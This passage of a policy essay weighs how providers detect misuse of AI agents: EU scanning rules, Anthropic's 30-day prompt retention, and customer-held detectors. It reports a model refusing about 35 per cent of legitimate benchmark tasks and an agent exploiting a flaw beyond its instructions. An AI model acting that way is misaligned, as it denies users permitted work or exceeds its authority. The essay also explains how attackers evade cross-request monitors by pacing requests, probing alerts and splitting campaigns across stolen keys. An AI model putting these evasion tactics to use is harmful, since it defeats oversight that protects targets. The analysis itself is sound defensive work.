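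They argued that discussion of online child abuse is too general. Offenders exchanging known images, an adult grooming a child and teenagers sharing pictures of themselves are different problems. A service should assess a method's risks and benefits separately for each. Matching known images may suit offenders who exchange them. For grooming, they suggested a language model that runs entirely on the child's phone and warns the child, without automatically telling anyone else.

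Levy and Robinson proposed that child-protection groups in several countries should have to agree on which pictures go on the secret list. Cryptographic proofs could then show that every phone had received the list the groups approved. This would make it much harder for a bribed employee or a single government to add a picture.

This answers the objection about secret tampering better than the one about wider purposes. A parliament can openly pass a law requiring a broader search, and no proof about the list would prevent that. The two papers therefore differ mostly over how far to trust public institutions to keep the search narrow. Since 2022, the European Union has been testing whether institutions can do this.

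### The European rules in December 2026

The European Commission's original proposal for a child-abuse regulation, which opponents call Chat Control, included client-side scanning of encrypted messages. The European Parliament rejected the scanning, and the member states eventually did too (Rudl 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). Negotiations on the rest of the proposal continue.

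In the meantime, a temporary exemption from EU privacy law allowed services to scan messages voluntarily. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending it, according to Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026), and the exemption expired on 3 April. The next day, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced that they would keep scanning, Agence Europe reported in *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*.

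The member states revived the exemption in July. Members of Parliament voted 314 to 276 in favor of rejecting it, but rejection required 361 votes. These figures come from Patrick Breyer, a prominent opponent, quoted in Tsai's blog post *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (2025). The new interim rules last until 3 April 2028. At Parliament's request, they exclude end-to-end encrypted services, according to CADE Project's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026).

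The permanent rules remain unsettled. At least nine governments want to let services look for known images, new images and grooming, according to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Parliament wants searches to cover only known material and to target specific users, with a judge's approval. The negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages.

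That agreement now looks less secure. On 2 December, Reuter (2026) reported in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* on a leaked proposal from Ireland, which chairs the member states' negotiations. The proposal would remove the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning and demanded that lawyers' communications remain confidential. Removing the protection would not by itself force any service to scan.

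*EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) publicised an open letter in which nearly 600 security and privacy scientists opposed indiscriminate scanning. When Reuter wrote, the negotiators had not reached a deal but hoped to finish on 8 December. If they fail, the interim rules stay in force.

The European record partly supports both sides of the argument. Governments pushed for searches for more than known images, as critics had predicted, but public opposition and elected politicians have so far kept the law from covering encrypted messages. The interim rules cover messages between people, so they probably don't apply to a company's exchanges with an AI agent.

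### What carries over to agents

Apple could scan for the fingerprints of known images because somebody had already identified those images. AI providers can do the same with pictures that users upload. A cyberattack in progress has no such fingerprint, because the attacker can write new code for each target and much of the work resembles ordinary system administration. Some pieces do recur, such as the fixed instruction that Alibaba used to extract Claude's reasoning. A provider needs a classifier to detect the rest, and classifiers make far more mistakes than fingerprint matching.

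Those mistakes would undermine Apple's threshold. Suppose a provider sealed every flagged request and could open an account's sealed requests only once it had 30. At Apple's assumed error rate of one in a million, an honest customer would reach 30 flags after about 30 million requests. The classifier in the earlier worked example wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent requests, so the same customer would reach 30 flags after about 3,000 requests. A company with a few busy agents might make 3,000 requests in a day.

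The provider could restart the count after every 200 requests, but the campaign in that example produces only about six flags per 200 requests, so it would almost never reach 30. Secret sharing can enforce whatever threshold the provider chooses, but a weak classifier remains just as inaccurate.

Apple's design also counts each account separately. Shares from one account can't help rebuild another account's key, so a person could keep 20 abuse images in each of five accounts without reaching the threshold in any of them. Abelson and colleagues pointed out that a company's server can group similar material from many accounts to make detection more reliable, but a scanner on one phone can't. A detector that runs only on one customer's records has the same limitation.

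Consent is a smaller problem for AI providers than it was for Apple. Apple's users could avoid the scan by giving up iCloud Photos, but they had no part in designing it. Large companies negotiate their contracts with AI providers and can switch providers if they dislike the terms, and many already monitor their employees' computers. The objection that a scanner works against the owner of the device is therefore weaker when the owner is a bank that has agreed to it. The objection remains strong for people who weren't party to the contract, such as the law firm's clients. Small businesses also have less say than large ones because they often have to accept standard terms.

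The most important difference is that an AI provider already processes prompts in readable form, unless sealed hardware prevents it. An encrypted messaging service would need a scanner on the phone because its servers receive only encrypted messages. An AI provider can run its classifier on its own servers, where attackers can't reverse-engineer it as they did NeuralHash. The provider can also compare activity across customers there if its contracts allow.

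If sealed hardware did hide the prompts, many of the objections to Apple's plan would apply again. Customers would have to trust a detector whose targets they might not be able to inspect, because publishing them would help attackers avoid detection. A government could also order the provider to add new targets. But while providers can still read prompts, keeping them for a few weeks is much simpler than private matching or secret sharing.

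## Keeping every prompt for thirty days

Anthropic chose the simple method, and since 9 June 2026 it has by default stored every prompt sent to its most capable models, and every answer they give, for 30 days. Business customers with zero data retention (ZDR) had to give it up to use these models or stay with older ones.

The change took some months to prepare. In April, Anthropic announced that it had finished an internal report on how new retention policies could improve its safeguards.

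### What Anthropic stores and who can read it

The rule applies to covered models, Anthropic's label for models that it considers much more capable than earlier ones and more dangerous if misused. Anthropic's *Covered Models* (2026) lists versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. The two share an underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards against hacking and biological misuse and is generally available, while only approved partners can use Mythos. Other Claude models keep their existing terms, so a bank can have zero data retention for an older model and 30-day retention for Fable, as long as it uses them in separate workspaces.

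Consumers and businesses without ZDR noticed no difference, because Anthropic was already keeping their data. But the rule overrode agreements that ZDR customers had negotiated, and they could not opt out, as the research firm Forrester warned its clients in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026).

Automated systems check the stored data for signs of misuse. Anthropic says it keeps the data because some attacks, such as espionage, extortion and the repeated rewording of a refused prompt, can be seen only across many requests. According to Forrester, Anthropic also wants to find new jailbreaks and reduce false alarms. Storing the data lets a cheap model scan everything and pass suspicious material to a better one without making the customer wait, as Anthropic described in an earlier safeguards plan. Such scanning would justify keeping data for hours, but not for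 a month.

The June version of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* allowed employees to read a conversation only if it was flagged for "potential serious harm" or the customer asked in writing. Reviewers had to use software that prevented copying, downloading and export. Anthropic has since weakened the policy's commitments, though its practices may not have changed. Human review now requires a "controlled access path", and a flag for "potential harm" is only one example of what can open it. The policy no longer includes the sentence about copying and export.

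Both versions limit review to a small group of approved staff and record every access in a tamper-proof log that reviewers can't suppress. Eligible customers can also get access logs and use their own encryption keys. Anthropic published a white paper on these controls. According to Forrester, the paper also covers when Anthropic keeps data for longer than 30 days.

Anthropic automatically deletes prompts after 30 days, with exceptions. In June the exceptions were safety investigations and legal requirements. Under the current policy, a flag from an automated system is enough for Anthropic to keep the content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

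The exception for flagged content could be larger than it sounds. If the systems flagged 1 per cent of traffic and Anthropic kept all of it for two years, the flagged store would eventually hold about seven days' worth of traffic (730 × 0.01). At 5 per cent, it would hold about 36 days' worth, more than the thirty days' worth in the main store. Anthropic's policy doesn't include the actual rate.

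### Whether thirty days is long enough

Anthropic's policy gives a reason for keeping records but not for choosing 30 days. The figure matches OpenAI's default for API logs, so it may be an industry habit. The campaigns in Anthropic's threat reports provide a rough test of the 30-day period.

| Activity | Reported length | Share still on record at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on about 30 AI companies through stolen keys | 4 days | All |
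| DeepSeek's copying campaign | 14 days | All |
| Xiaomi's copying campaign | 20 days | All |
| Attacks through a key stolen by people linked to ShinyHunters | about 3 weeks | All |
| Political hacker's campaign through stolen keys | about a month | All or nearly all |
| Alibaba's copying campaign | May to July 2026 | About a third |
| Break-ins at Vietnamese telecoms companies and agencies | 9 months | About a ninth |

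Some of these are only the periods Anthropic measured, and the activity may have lasted longer. Thirty days would still cover most of them, and a detector can work from part of a campaign. A month of Alibaba's requests would have been plenty to recognise the copying. In a longer campaign, the provider loses the beginning, which may show how an intruder got in and who the first victims were.

A patient attacker is a bigger problem. In the earlier worked example, a provider needed about 700 linked requests before a group of accounts was as likely to be a campaign as not. To make 700 requests in 30 days, a campaign has to average about 23 a day. Below that rate, old requests drop out of the record as fast as new ones arrive and the total never reaches 700, so the provider can no longer count on catching every attack that continues long enough.

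Anthropic could partly avoid this by carrying the score forward, since it keeps classifier results for longer than the text. But a reviewer checking the alarm would still lack the older text. Slowing to 23 requests a day also deprives the attacker of most of the speed that makes agents worth using.

Anthropic found the nine-month campaign in Vietnam only through ad hoc hunting. This was a different kind of failure, because a longer record would not have helped if nobody examined it.

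*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, summarises Anthropic's figures on monitoring its internal use of Claude. The monitors sampled 0.2 per cent of the category of traffic that contained all the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk. Anthropic's retention policy doesn't give a comparable figure for customers' stored data.

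Thirty days is sometimes too short. According to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar, the earliest of Anthropic's own testing incidents happened in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The customer rule doesn't apply to Anthropic's tests, but if Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after thirty days, the April transcript would have been gone before the review began.

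ai.rud.is describes another case. For 11 months, a setting switched off the biology classifiers that should have blocked dangerous requests from about 50,000 people doing feedback work for Anthropic's vendors. The same setting stopped the system from recording what the classifiers would have flagged. Anthropic later ran a new classifier over the transcripts it had kept. Apart from authorised testing, this flagged 62, none of which showed worrying misuse. Stored text let Anthropic check for harm after its live safeguards had failed, which ZDR would have made impossible. A 30-day store would have covered only the last of those 11 months.

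### How customers reacted

Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 within a day of the release, Reuters reported, citing The Verge. Microsoft's lawyers were still assessing the retention rule, even though the company was selling Fable to its own cloud customers. The company worried that a safety flag could expose its data, or its customers' data, to a rival during an investigation, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*.

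The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. It keeps the questions private because a developer that had seen them could train a model to pass. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reported that the foundation would publish results if it could run the tests without handing over the questions.

Evidence about other customers is thinner. DeepLearning.AI wrote in *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* that "many businesses declined to use Fable 5" but gave no number. Willing (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, but did not name any. Anthropic said that the companies it consulted generally saw the value of retention, but many found it difficult to use models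 that required it.

Spending data doesn't show how much the rule mattered. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* that Fable 5 accounted for 8 per cent of July spending on Anthropic's models among companies that use Ramp's payment cards, which put it third, well behind Opus 4.8 at 28 per cent. Willison thought the reason was its price, and most companies paying by card probably never had ZDR to lose. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, so the rule evidently didn't stop it from growing, but customers who refused Fable could still buy its other models.

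Anthropic's August 2026 risk report called retention "essential" for stopping sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests, according to Axios. In the report, Anthropic also predicted that the rule would be unpopular and worried that competitors might not follow. The unpopularity was easy to predict by then, because the rule had been in force for about two months and Microsoft had already reacted. OpenAI announced its zero-retention plan about a week after the report.

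By early September Anthropic had announced an alternative to the 30-day rule in which customers hold the records themselves, and it offered eligible customers ZDR on Fable until this was ready. In *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, Bonifacic (2026) reported in late November that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. The 30-day rule is still the default for everyone else, and the temporary offer doesn't include Mythos.

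That offer is hard to reconcile with calling retention essential. Anthropic's main example of an attack that is hard to spot without monitoring is the theft of an enterprise customer's credentials, and the exemption went to enterprise customers. Anthropic limits the risk by restricting the offer mainly to customers' own internal applications and keeping its live classifiers running, and it can withdraw ZDR after misuse. But requests from an intruder with a stolen key may look like those from an internal application.

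### Theft and court orders

A month of prompts from banks, law firms and software companies would be valuable to a thief. The rule makes the most difference when the theft is quick. Someone who breaks in and copies the store once gets 30 days of traffic under the rule, but only the flagged material under ZDR. Someone who stays inside for 60 days and can read requests as they arrive gets 90 days of traffic under the rule and 60 under ZDR.

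Access logs would help Anthropic investigate a breach, and a customer that controls the encryption key can cut off further access, but neither recovers data already copied. Anthropic's controls have also failed before, though not in a way that exposed customer data. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key that gave them access to Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, for about two weeks. ai.rud.is reported that Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of hearing about it and fixed the flaw the same day.

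A court can also override the deletion date. In 2025, the court hearing The New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had erased. The users had no part in the dispute. OpenAI said the order didn't affect ZDR customers because it had never kept their data, as *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* recounts.

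Anthropic's deletion promise excludes data that the law requires it to keep. A short retention period still helps, because a court order can't recover data the company has already deleted. But if the order also covers new data, the store grows every day. After 180 days under such an order, a 30-day store would hold 210 days of prompts.

Governments can also ask for data, and Anthropic processes requests from law enforcement agencies. Forrester linked the 30-day window to a White House order that uses the same number, but the match is probably a coincidence. The order is about giving officials early access to advanced models, and it doesn't give them customers' prompts.

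A law firm may find any retention period too long. An opponent in a lawsuit might try to get the firm's prompts from the provider, and even an unsuccessful attempt would mean a fight over privileged material. A retailer using Fable to write product descriptions faces much less risk.

### When the provider is also a rival

Microsoft's worry is reasonable for any company that competes with its AI supplier. Anthropic sells a coding agent, and so do some of its customers. If an automated system flags a prompt containing a customer's unreleased code, a competitor's employee may read it.

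Anthropic responds that it will not train on the data or use it for anything except safety, and that only approved reviewers can see it. The logs make casual browsing risky for a reviewer, but they can't show what the reviewer remembered afterwards, and only eligible customers can get them. The removal of the June promise that reviewers couldn't copy or export anything matters because that promise addressed this objection most directly.

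Even if Anthropic never looked at the test questions, the ARC Prize Foundation couldn't prove this to people who doubted the results. ZDR doesn't completely solve this problem, because the questions still pass through Anthropic's servers in readable form. But it shortens the time in which anything could go wrong from a month to the moments needed to answer.

### What privacy law allows

The GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, protects personal data, so it doesn't cover a secret formula that identifies nobody. Companies may keep records under the GDPR, but they must limit personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose and keep it in identifiable form no longer than that purpose requires. Willing's claim that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR is therefore too strong.

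Anthropic has a serious argument under that test. The GDPR's preamble recognises fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests, and a detector can't look for patterns across requests that have been deleted. Anthropic would find it harder to prove that it needs the full text of everyone's prompts for a month. If summaries, or seven days of text, caught nearly as much, a regulator could reasonably ask why Anthropic keeps more. If OpenAI's system works, that question becomes harder to avoid, because OpenAI promises to detect the same patterns without keeping readable data of its own.

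Other duties don't depend on the GDPR. JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* cites US health-privacy law, attorney–client privilege and financial confidentiality. JetStream sells security services and benefits from companies' concern, but these obligations are real. Some allow a supplier to store data securely, as Anthropic's arrangement for patient records shows. A customer may also have promised its own clients more than the law requires, and a safety exception in Anthropic's policy doesn't release the customer from that promise.

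### Who decides what counts as misuse

The rule lets Anthropic decide which models are covered, what its systems flag and when a person may look. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* complains that neither company has published its criteria for calling something a cyberattack or "unsafe", or an independent audit of its design. The terms can also change easily, as the change from "potential serious harm" to "potential harm" shows.

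This would matter less if Fable's safeguards rarely made mistakes. Anthropic says the safeguards hand the conversation to a weaker model in under 5 per cent of sessions, and Forrester notes that Anthropic tuned them to be cautious. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35 per cent of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, an independent test of long professional tasks, treating science questions as possible hacking or biology problems. Anthropic's retention policy doesn't make clear whether such a refusal counts as a flag that lets Anthropic keep the data for longer. If it does, much of a research laboratory's work could be kept for two years even though the laboratory had done nothing wrong.

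Anthropic has a good reason not to publish exact triggers, since attackers would test their prompts against them. It could still publish broad categories, the share of stored traffic it flags, how often a person reads that traffic and how many flags prove to be mistakes. These figures would not help an attacker much, and customers could use them to judge whether "potential harm" means a few conversations a year or a few hundred a day.

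### What retention has caught so far

There is no public case in which the 30-day rule caught misuse that ZDR would have hidden. Such a case would have to involve a covered model and a customer who would otherwise have had ZDR, because Anthropic was already storing almost everyone else's data.

The closest thing to evidence comes from the August risk report. According to ai.rud.is, it states that Anthropic had seen attackers use compromised accounts or keys against the customers who owned them, and had caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. That supports keeping some history but doesn't establish that full prompts were needed, since a sudden change in volume or a run of classifier flags might have been enough. The blog's summary doesn't specify which models were involved, how far back the investigators looked or whether any victim had a ZDR agreement.

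Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) can't show what Anthropic gained by extending retention to customers who had been exempt. Nearly all its cases involved weaker models, and the one copying campaign that reached a covered model probably ran through fraudulent accounts without ZDR, whose data Anthropic would have kept anyway. The cases may still justify retention in general.

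The rule may still be useful. It was less than three months old at the end of the period the report covers, and some investigations may still be secret. In the experiments described earlier, detectors that looked across sessions caught many attacks that single-session detectors missed, so a month of records should help at least sometimes. But Anthropic asked its most cautious customers to accept a definite loss of privacy for a benefit that is still only inferred from laboratory tests and other customers' cases.

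Anthropic could measure the benefit with data it already has. For each confirmed case of misuse on a covered model, it could check whether its single-request classifiers had raised an alarm and how far back investigators needed to look. If they needed only three days of history in most cases, keeping prompts for thirty days would be hard to defend. If they often needed records more than three weeks old, customers would have a much better reason to accept the rule, and Anthropic might have to consider keeping prompts for longer.

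## Running the provider's detectors on records the customer holds

A customer can also store the records itself and let the provider's software read them there. OpenAI previewed a design of this kind, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August 2026, and Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September. Both would let businesses use the newest models without accepting the 30-day rule.

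If a campaign stays inside one organisation, running the provider's detectors on the customer's records could restore most of the detection that ZDR takes away. In the earlier worked example, the provider confirmed about half the campaigns by rereading the text from suspicious groups of accounts. Under ordinary ZDR the provider no longer has that text, but here the customer keeps it, and the provider's software can reread it if all the accounts in a group belong to that customer.

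### How the two designs work

In both designs, the customer's agent sends a request, the provider's model answers it, and the exchange goes into storage that the customer controls. The provider's software later reads many exchanges together. If it finds a suspicious pattern, it raises an alert, and the customer's own staff look at the text that triggered it.

OpenAI and Anthropic described the main parts in their announcements, and Pogorelec reported how EFS works in its public beta. The table shows the strictest version of each design.

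| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the records sit | On infrastructure the customer controls | In the customer's own cloud storage |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer |
| What reads the records | OpenAI's automated systems | Anthropic's automated systems, or the cloud company's on some services |
| What the customer receives | The full alert | A "Safety Case" containing no prompts or responses |
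| What the provider receives | The alert's category and severity | A report from the customer's security team |
| Who may suspend access | OpenAI decides whether to act on an alert | The announcement gives no rule |
| How a customer appeals | By choosing records to share with OpenAI | The announcement gives no procedure |
| State in December 2026 | In tests with early customers in August, with no later news | In public beta since 23 November |

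EFS has three parts: storage in the customer's cloud account, customer-managed keys and fully automated review. A customer can choose any of them, so a company that picks only the keys still leaves its data with Anthropic. Anthropic says the detector examines "a rolling window of traffic" but doesn't give the window's length. The detector looks for attempts to develop hacking or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. It can also catch an agent that exceeds its instructions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database.

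The customer's security team can collect a Safety Case from its storage and feed it into the system the team already uses for other alarms. The team then reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic (Abdullahi 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*).

OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores the records on its own servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff would have no copy of the keys. The detector would still need to decrypt the records, so their confidentiality depends largely on which programs can use the keys, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how it will control this.

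The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that the technical details were not public at the preview. OpenAI planned to publish them in a white paper in September and start the rollout that month. It doesn't appear to have announced either by early December, though it may have begun the rollout privately. Without the white paper, it's hard to judge how far back the detector searches or how it identifies related interactions.

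The two companies also divide authority differently. OpenAI receives a signal about every risk its software identifies, whether or not the customer cooperates, and can use it to decide on enforcement. But its staff have to decide without seeing the evidence. If they suspend a law firm by mistake, the firm may have to choose between disclosing privileged documents and remaining suspended. According to Anthropic's announcement, the customer's staff decide what happens after a flag, and one customer praised the arrangement for giving them "control of what's done" at that point.

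### The provider's software still reads the content

MindStudio, which sells software for building agents, objected that EFS isn't zero data retention as most buyers understand the term. The customer stores the data, but Anthropic keeps standing permission to read it, so MindStudio suggested "zero data custody" as a more accurate name.

That seems a fair description, although keeping the records with the customer gives some protection. A thief who copied Anthropic's own storage would not find a month of the bank's prompts there. An attacker would be more dangerous after taking over the detector, which has permission to open many customers' stores.

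A customer with its own key can partly monitor the detector through the key's log. The log shows that the detector opened a record but not what it was looking for, so a customer couldn't tell from the log if Anthropic changed the detector to look for something else. Critics of Apple's photo scanning raised much the same objection, but unlike Apple's users, a bank can negotiate the terms and withdraw the key.

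Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, considered OpenAI's architecture entirely feasible but difficult to verify, according to the Chinese trade article *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (CBINEWS, 2026). Gogia also pointed out that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. If the detector keeps a running score or a summary outside the customer's storage between readings, some information about the content has left that storage. Neither company explains in its announcement what the detector retains, or where.

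One sentence in Anthropic's documentation is also hard to reconcile with the promise of no human access. Pogorelec reported that neither Anthropic's nor the cloud companies' staff can review the content under EFS. But Anthropic lists EFS as one of three data arrangements and applies its two-year exception for flagged content "regardless of arrangement".

The sentence may be left over from the older form of ZDR. If it does apply to EFS, a flag could let Anthropic keep the text that the customer most wanted to hold itself. The banks that helped with the design evidently considered exceptions too. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Scott DePasquale, who heads a risk centre for the largest US banks, as saying that eight members had defined "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look". A bank signing up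 should find out which of these statements its contract follows.

### When the customer is the attacker

If an outsider steals the bank's key, the bank wants to know and will probably act quickly. If an employee misuses the agent, the bank's security team is again a good choice of reviewer. But if the people who run the company are the attackers, they will learn from an alert sent to the company that they have been detected.

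If the customer is the attacker, they could ignore an alert or report to Anthropic that it was a false alarm. They could also compare versions of a task to see which ones trigger alerts, then use one that doesn't. A provider could withhold alerts from customers it suspects, but it would then have to withhold some from honest customers too, since it often can't tell them apart.

OpenAI's design looks stronger here because OpenAI automatically receives the category and severity. EFS may have a similar channel that Anthropic hasn't described. If Anthropic keeps classifier results under EFS, as it does under its older ZDR agreements, it would at least know that a customer had triggered many flags. Anthropic's live classifiers can also block an openly harmful request before anyone reviews it.

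A dishonest customer could also try to evade detection by deleting records or withdrawing the key. Providers can partly remedy this by refusing service. Anthropic already rejects requests to Fable 5 from organisations without the right retention settings, but a customer with the right settings could still delete last week's records. The provider could detect this by keeping a count of the records and a short code for each, much like the franking scheme described earlier, and could suspend the account if any went missing. Neither announcement mentions such a check.

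Even honest customers may delete records too soon for the detector to catch a slow campaign. The Stack reported that customers using EFS store the data "under their own retention policies". The campaign in the earlier worked example would have to make fewer than about 23 requests a day to stay under the detector's threshold if the customer kept records for 30 days, but it could make almost 100 a day if the customer kept them for only seven. Anthropic could prevent this by requiring a minimum retention period, and its contracts may already do so.

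Both providers therefore have to be careful about whom they admit. On its sign-up page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, Anthropic asks organisations to complete a form so that it can confirm their eligibility, and says that doing so does not guarantee access. OpenAI also limits its design to eligible customers.

Vetting works well against a newly registered shell company but less well against an established organisation whose aims the provider would dispute. If the biology platform described earlier, or a partner that served it, qualified for EFS, the alerts would go to people who presumably saw nothing wrong with the research.

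Honest companies can have reasons to stay quiet too. Suppose a bank learns from a Safety Case that its agent has broken into a supplier's database. Reporting this could expose the bank to a lawsuit, and its lawyers may advise it to say as little as possible. Anthropic needs this kind of report to learn how its models misbehave, and only the customer can read the transcript.

### One campaign, three customers

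Suppose a group wants to steal passwords from the staff of a small credit union. It has stolen one AI key from a bank and another from a law firm, and it owns a small software company that has passed the provider's vetting. Its agent uses the bank's key to probe the credit union's login servers over five sessions. The group uses the law firm's key to ask for polite emails telling staff to log in again. The software company's agent builds a copy of the login page and a program that stores whatever people type into it.

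Assume that the detector flags the bank's five sessions and the software company's work, but finds nothing unusual in the emails.

| Party | What it learns under Private Safety Processing | What it learns under EFS |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Somebody used its key to probe the credit union | The same |
| Law firm | Nothing | Nothing |
| Software company, run by the attackers | The detector noticed the login page | The same |
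| Provider | Two customers raised alerts, each with a category and a severity | Whatever the bank and the attackers choose to report |
| Credit union | Nothing, unless the bank warns it | The same |

In either design, the bank will probably cancel its key. That is a success, because a detector that judged each session alone might have missed the probing. But the group still has its emails and login page. If the bank also warns the credit union, the whole attack may fail, though neither announcement requires the bank to do so.

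OpenAI would have two alerts but couldn't see that they concern the same credit union. It could ask the software company for an explanation. The attackers would answer that a client had hired them to test its staff with fake phishing emails, and would send OpenAI carefully selected records. Honest security companies routinely sell such tests.

Under EFS, the bank might name the credit union in its report. That would be a better clue than a category and a severity, but Anthropic's staff could not search other customers' stores for that name. If the provider held everyone's records for 30 days, its software could search them all for the credit union and find the three accounts in minutes.

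Metadata might still link the three accounts if the attackers used the same network address for all of them. Payment details wouldn't, because the stolen keys are tied to the bank's and the law firm's own details. If the attackers avoided reusing addresses, neither provider would have much reason to look at the law firm.

### What would have to leave each store

OpenAI and Anthropic both cite misuse across accounts, but neither has described comparing one customer's records with another's. Some customers seem to assume that such comparisons can't happen. Cognition, which sells programming agents, said in Anthropic's announcement that "customer data and identities never leave our side". Another customer said of the logs that "they don't go anywhere else unless we want them to". If those statements are literally true, a provider can compare customers only through metadata and whatever it learns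 from alerts.

Alerts alone aren't enough to identify a campaign that spans several customers. Suppose 1,000 customers each raise one alert in a week, and two of those alerts belong to the same campaign. There are about 500,000 possible pairs of alerts, and if the alerts fall evenly into 15 combinations of category and severity, about 33,000 pairs will match by chance. Investigators couldn't check that many pairs, and they would have no evidence to check them with.

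Including the target in each alert could make the comparison practical. If there were 5,000 equally likely targets, only about seven pairs would match on everything by chance. The real number would be higher, because attackers and honest customers both concentrate on large organisations.

The target's name may be confidential, however. A law firm working on a secret takeover can't have its agent's alerts name the company its client wants to buy. The detector could send a code instead of the name, using the same method as message franking:

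code = MAC(K, name of target)

If every customer's detector uses the same secret key K, two alerts about the same credit union carry the same code. The code hides the name from the provider only if the provider can't access K. With K, the provider can compute the codes for all 5,000 possible targets in well under a second and find the one that matches.

In the three-customer example, codes attached to alerts would link the bank to the software company but not to the law firm, which raised no alert. To find the law firm's emails, the detector would have to send codes for ordinary sessions too. The provider would then receive a coded record of nearly every organisation that each customer's agents deal with, and could learn a lot from the patterns without decoding any names.

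After the bank reports the attack, the provider could also instruct every customer's detector to search that customer's records for the credit union's name. The law firm would receive an alert about emails that had seemed harmless before, and no text would have to leave its storage. This works only after somebody has caught part of the campaign, and a search for a large bank's name would bring up thousands of legitimate sessions.

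It would also create the power that critics of Apple's plan warned about. A provider that can search every customer's records for a credit union can search them for a journalist, and a government could order it to do so. Customers could insist on approving each search, but a malicious customer would refuse. The designs might permit such searches, but neither company's announcement describes them.

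### What agents lose

According to Anthropic, EFS doesn't change how the models behave, what they cost or how many requests a customer may make. It does remove several services that customers use to build agents. These restrictions come from Anthropic's documentation for its own API and may differ on the cloud companies' services.

| Service | What happens under EFS with ZDR |
|---|---|
| Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service | Does not run sessions |
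| Batch processing, for large jobs that can wait | Refuses new jobs |
| Structured outputs, which force answers into a fixed format | Unavailable on covered models if the customer uses its own key |
| Code execution on Anthropic's servers | Outside the arrangement; Anthropic may keep data for up to 30 days |
| Stored files | Outside the arrangement; Anthropic keeps them until deletion or expiry |
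| Newer versions of web search and web page retrieval | Outside the arrangement unless the customer turns off a filtering feature |

The first two also stop working for a customer that switches off only human review by Anthropic. Both have to store data, and batch processing stores it for 29 days. A law firm with that setting that wanted to check 100,000 documents overnight would have to send them as ordinary requests.

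Services that keep working but fall outside the arrangement may be riskier than those that stop. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block them. A developer who lets an agent run code on Anthropic's servers may see no error, while the data moves to a service with different retention rules. Web search can also do this by default, because its filtering feature relies on code execution. A bank's lawyers may have approved EFS without knowing that one setting in an agent's software sends some of the bank's data outside the arrangement.

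Customers can still build capable agents if they run them on their own machines. Claude can use a command line, edit text, store memories and operate a browser under EFS, since the customer's computers do that work. But if an agent writes a script and runs it on the customer's server, the detector can check only the script and any output that goes back to the model, not anything else the script did.

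The older form of ZDR lets customers host Managed Agents themselves and store the transcripts, but it normally excludes covered models. EFS makes the covered models available, but the hosted service isn't available under it. A customer that insists on ZDR may therefore have to choose between Anthropic's strongest models and its ready-made agent system.

Security companies face a similar choice with Anthropic's other models. The company's Cyber Verification Program reduces interruptions for approved professionals whose legitimate work triggers the hacking safeguards on Opus and Sonnet. The programme requires data retention, so a ZDR customer has to set up a separate workspace with retention turned on. It's reasonable to monitor people more closely when they receive more dangerous help, but a security company that has promised its clients that nobody will store their data can't use the programme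 for those clients.

### Who does the investigating

Large customers have mostly welcomed the new designs. Wells Fargo, which helped to shape EFS, wrote, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." Omar Santos, an engineer at Cisco, told Pogorelec that this balance was critical for security-sensitive organisations to adopt advanced AI more widely. The payments company Stripe liked being able to govern access with its own security controls. A customer that had worked with OpenAI on its design told Channel Insider that such close collaboration on security was uncommon.

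These customers worked with the providers or let the providers publish their praise, so they aren't a neutral sample. But they know what their regulators require, and several said they could now give the models work they had previously withheld. Their statements are good evidence that the designs solve a commercial problem. They are little help in judging how much misuse the designs detect, which no customer has reported.

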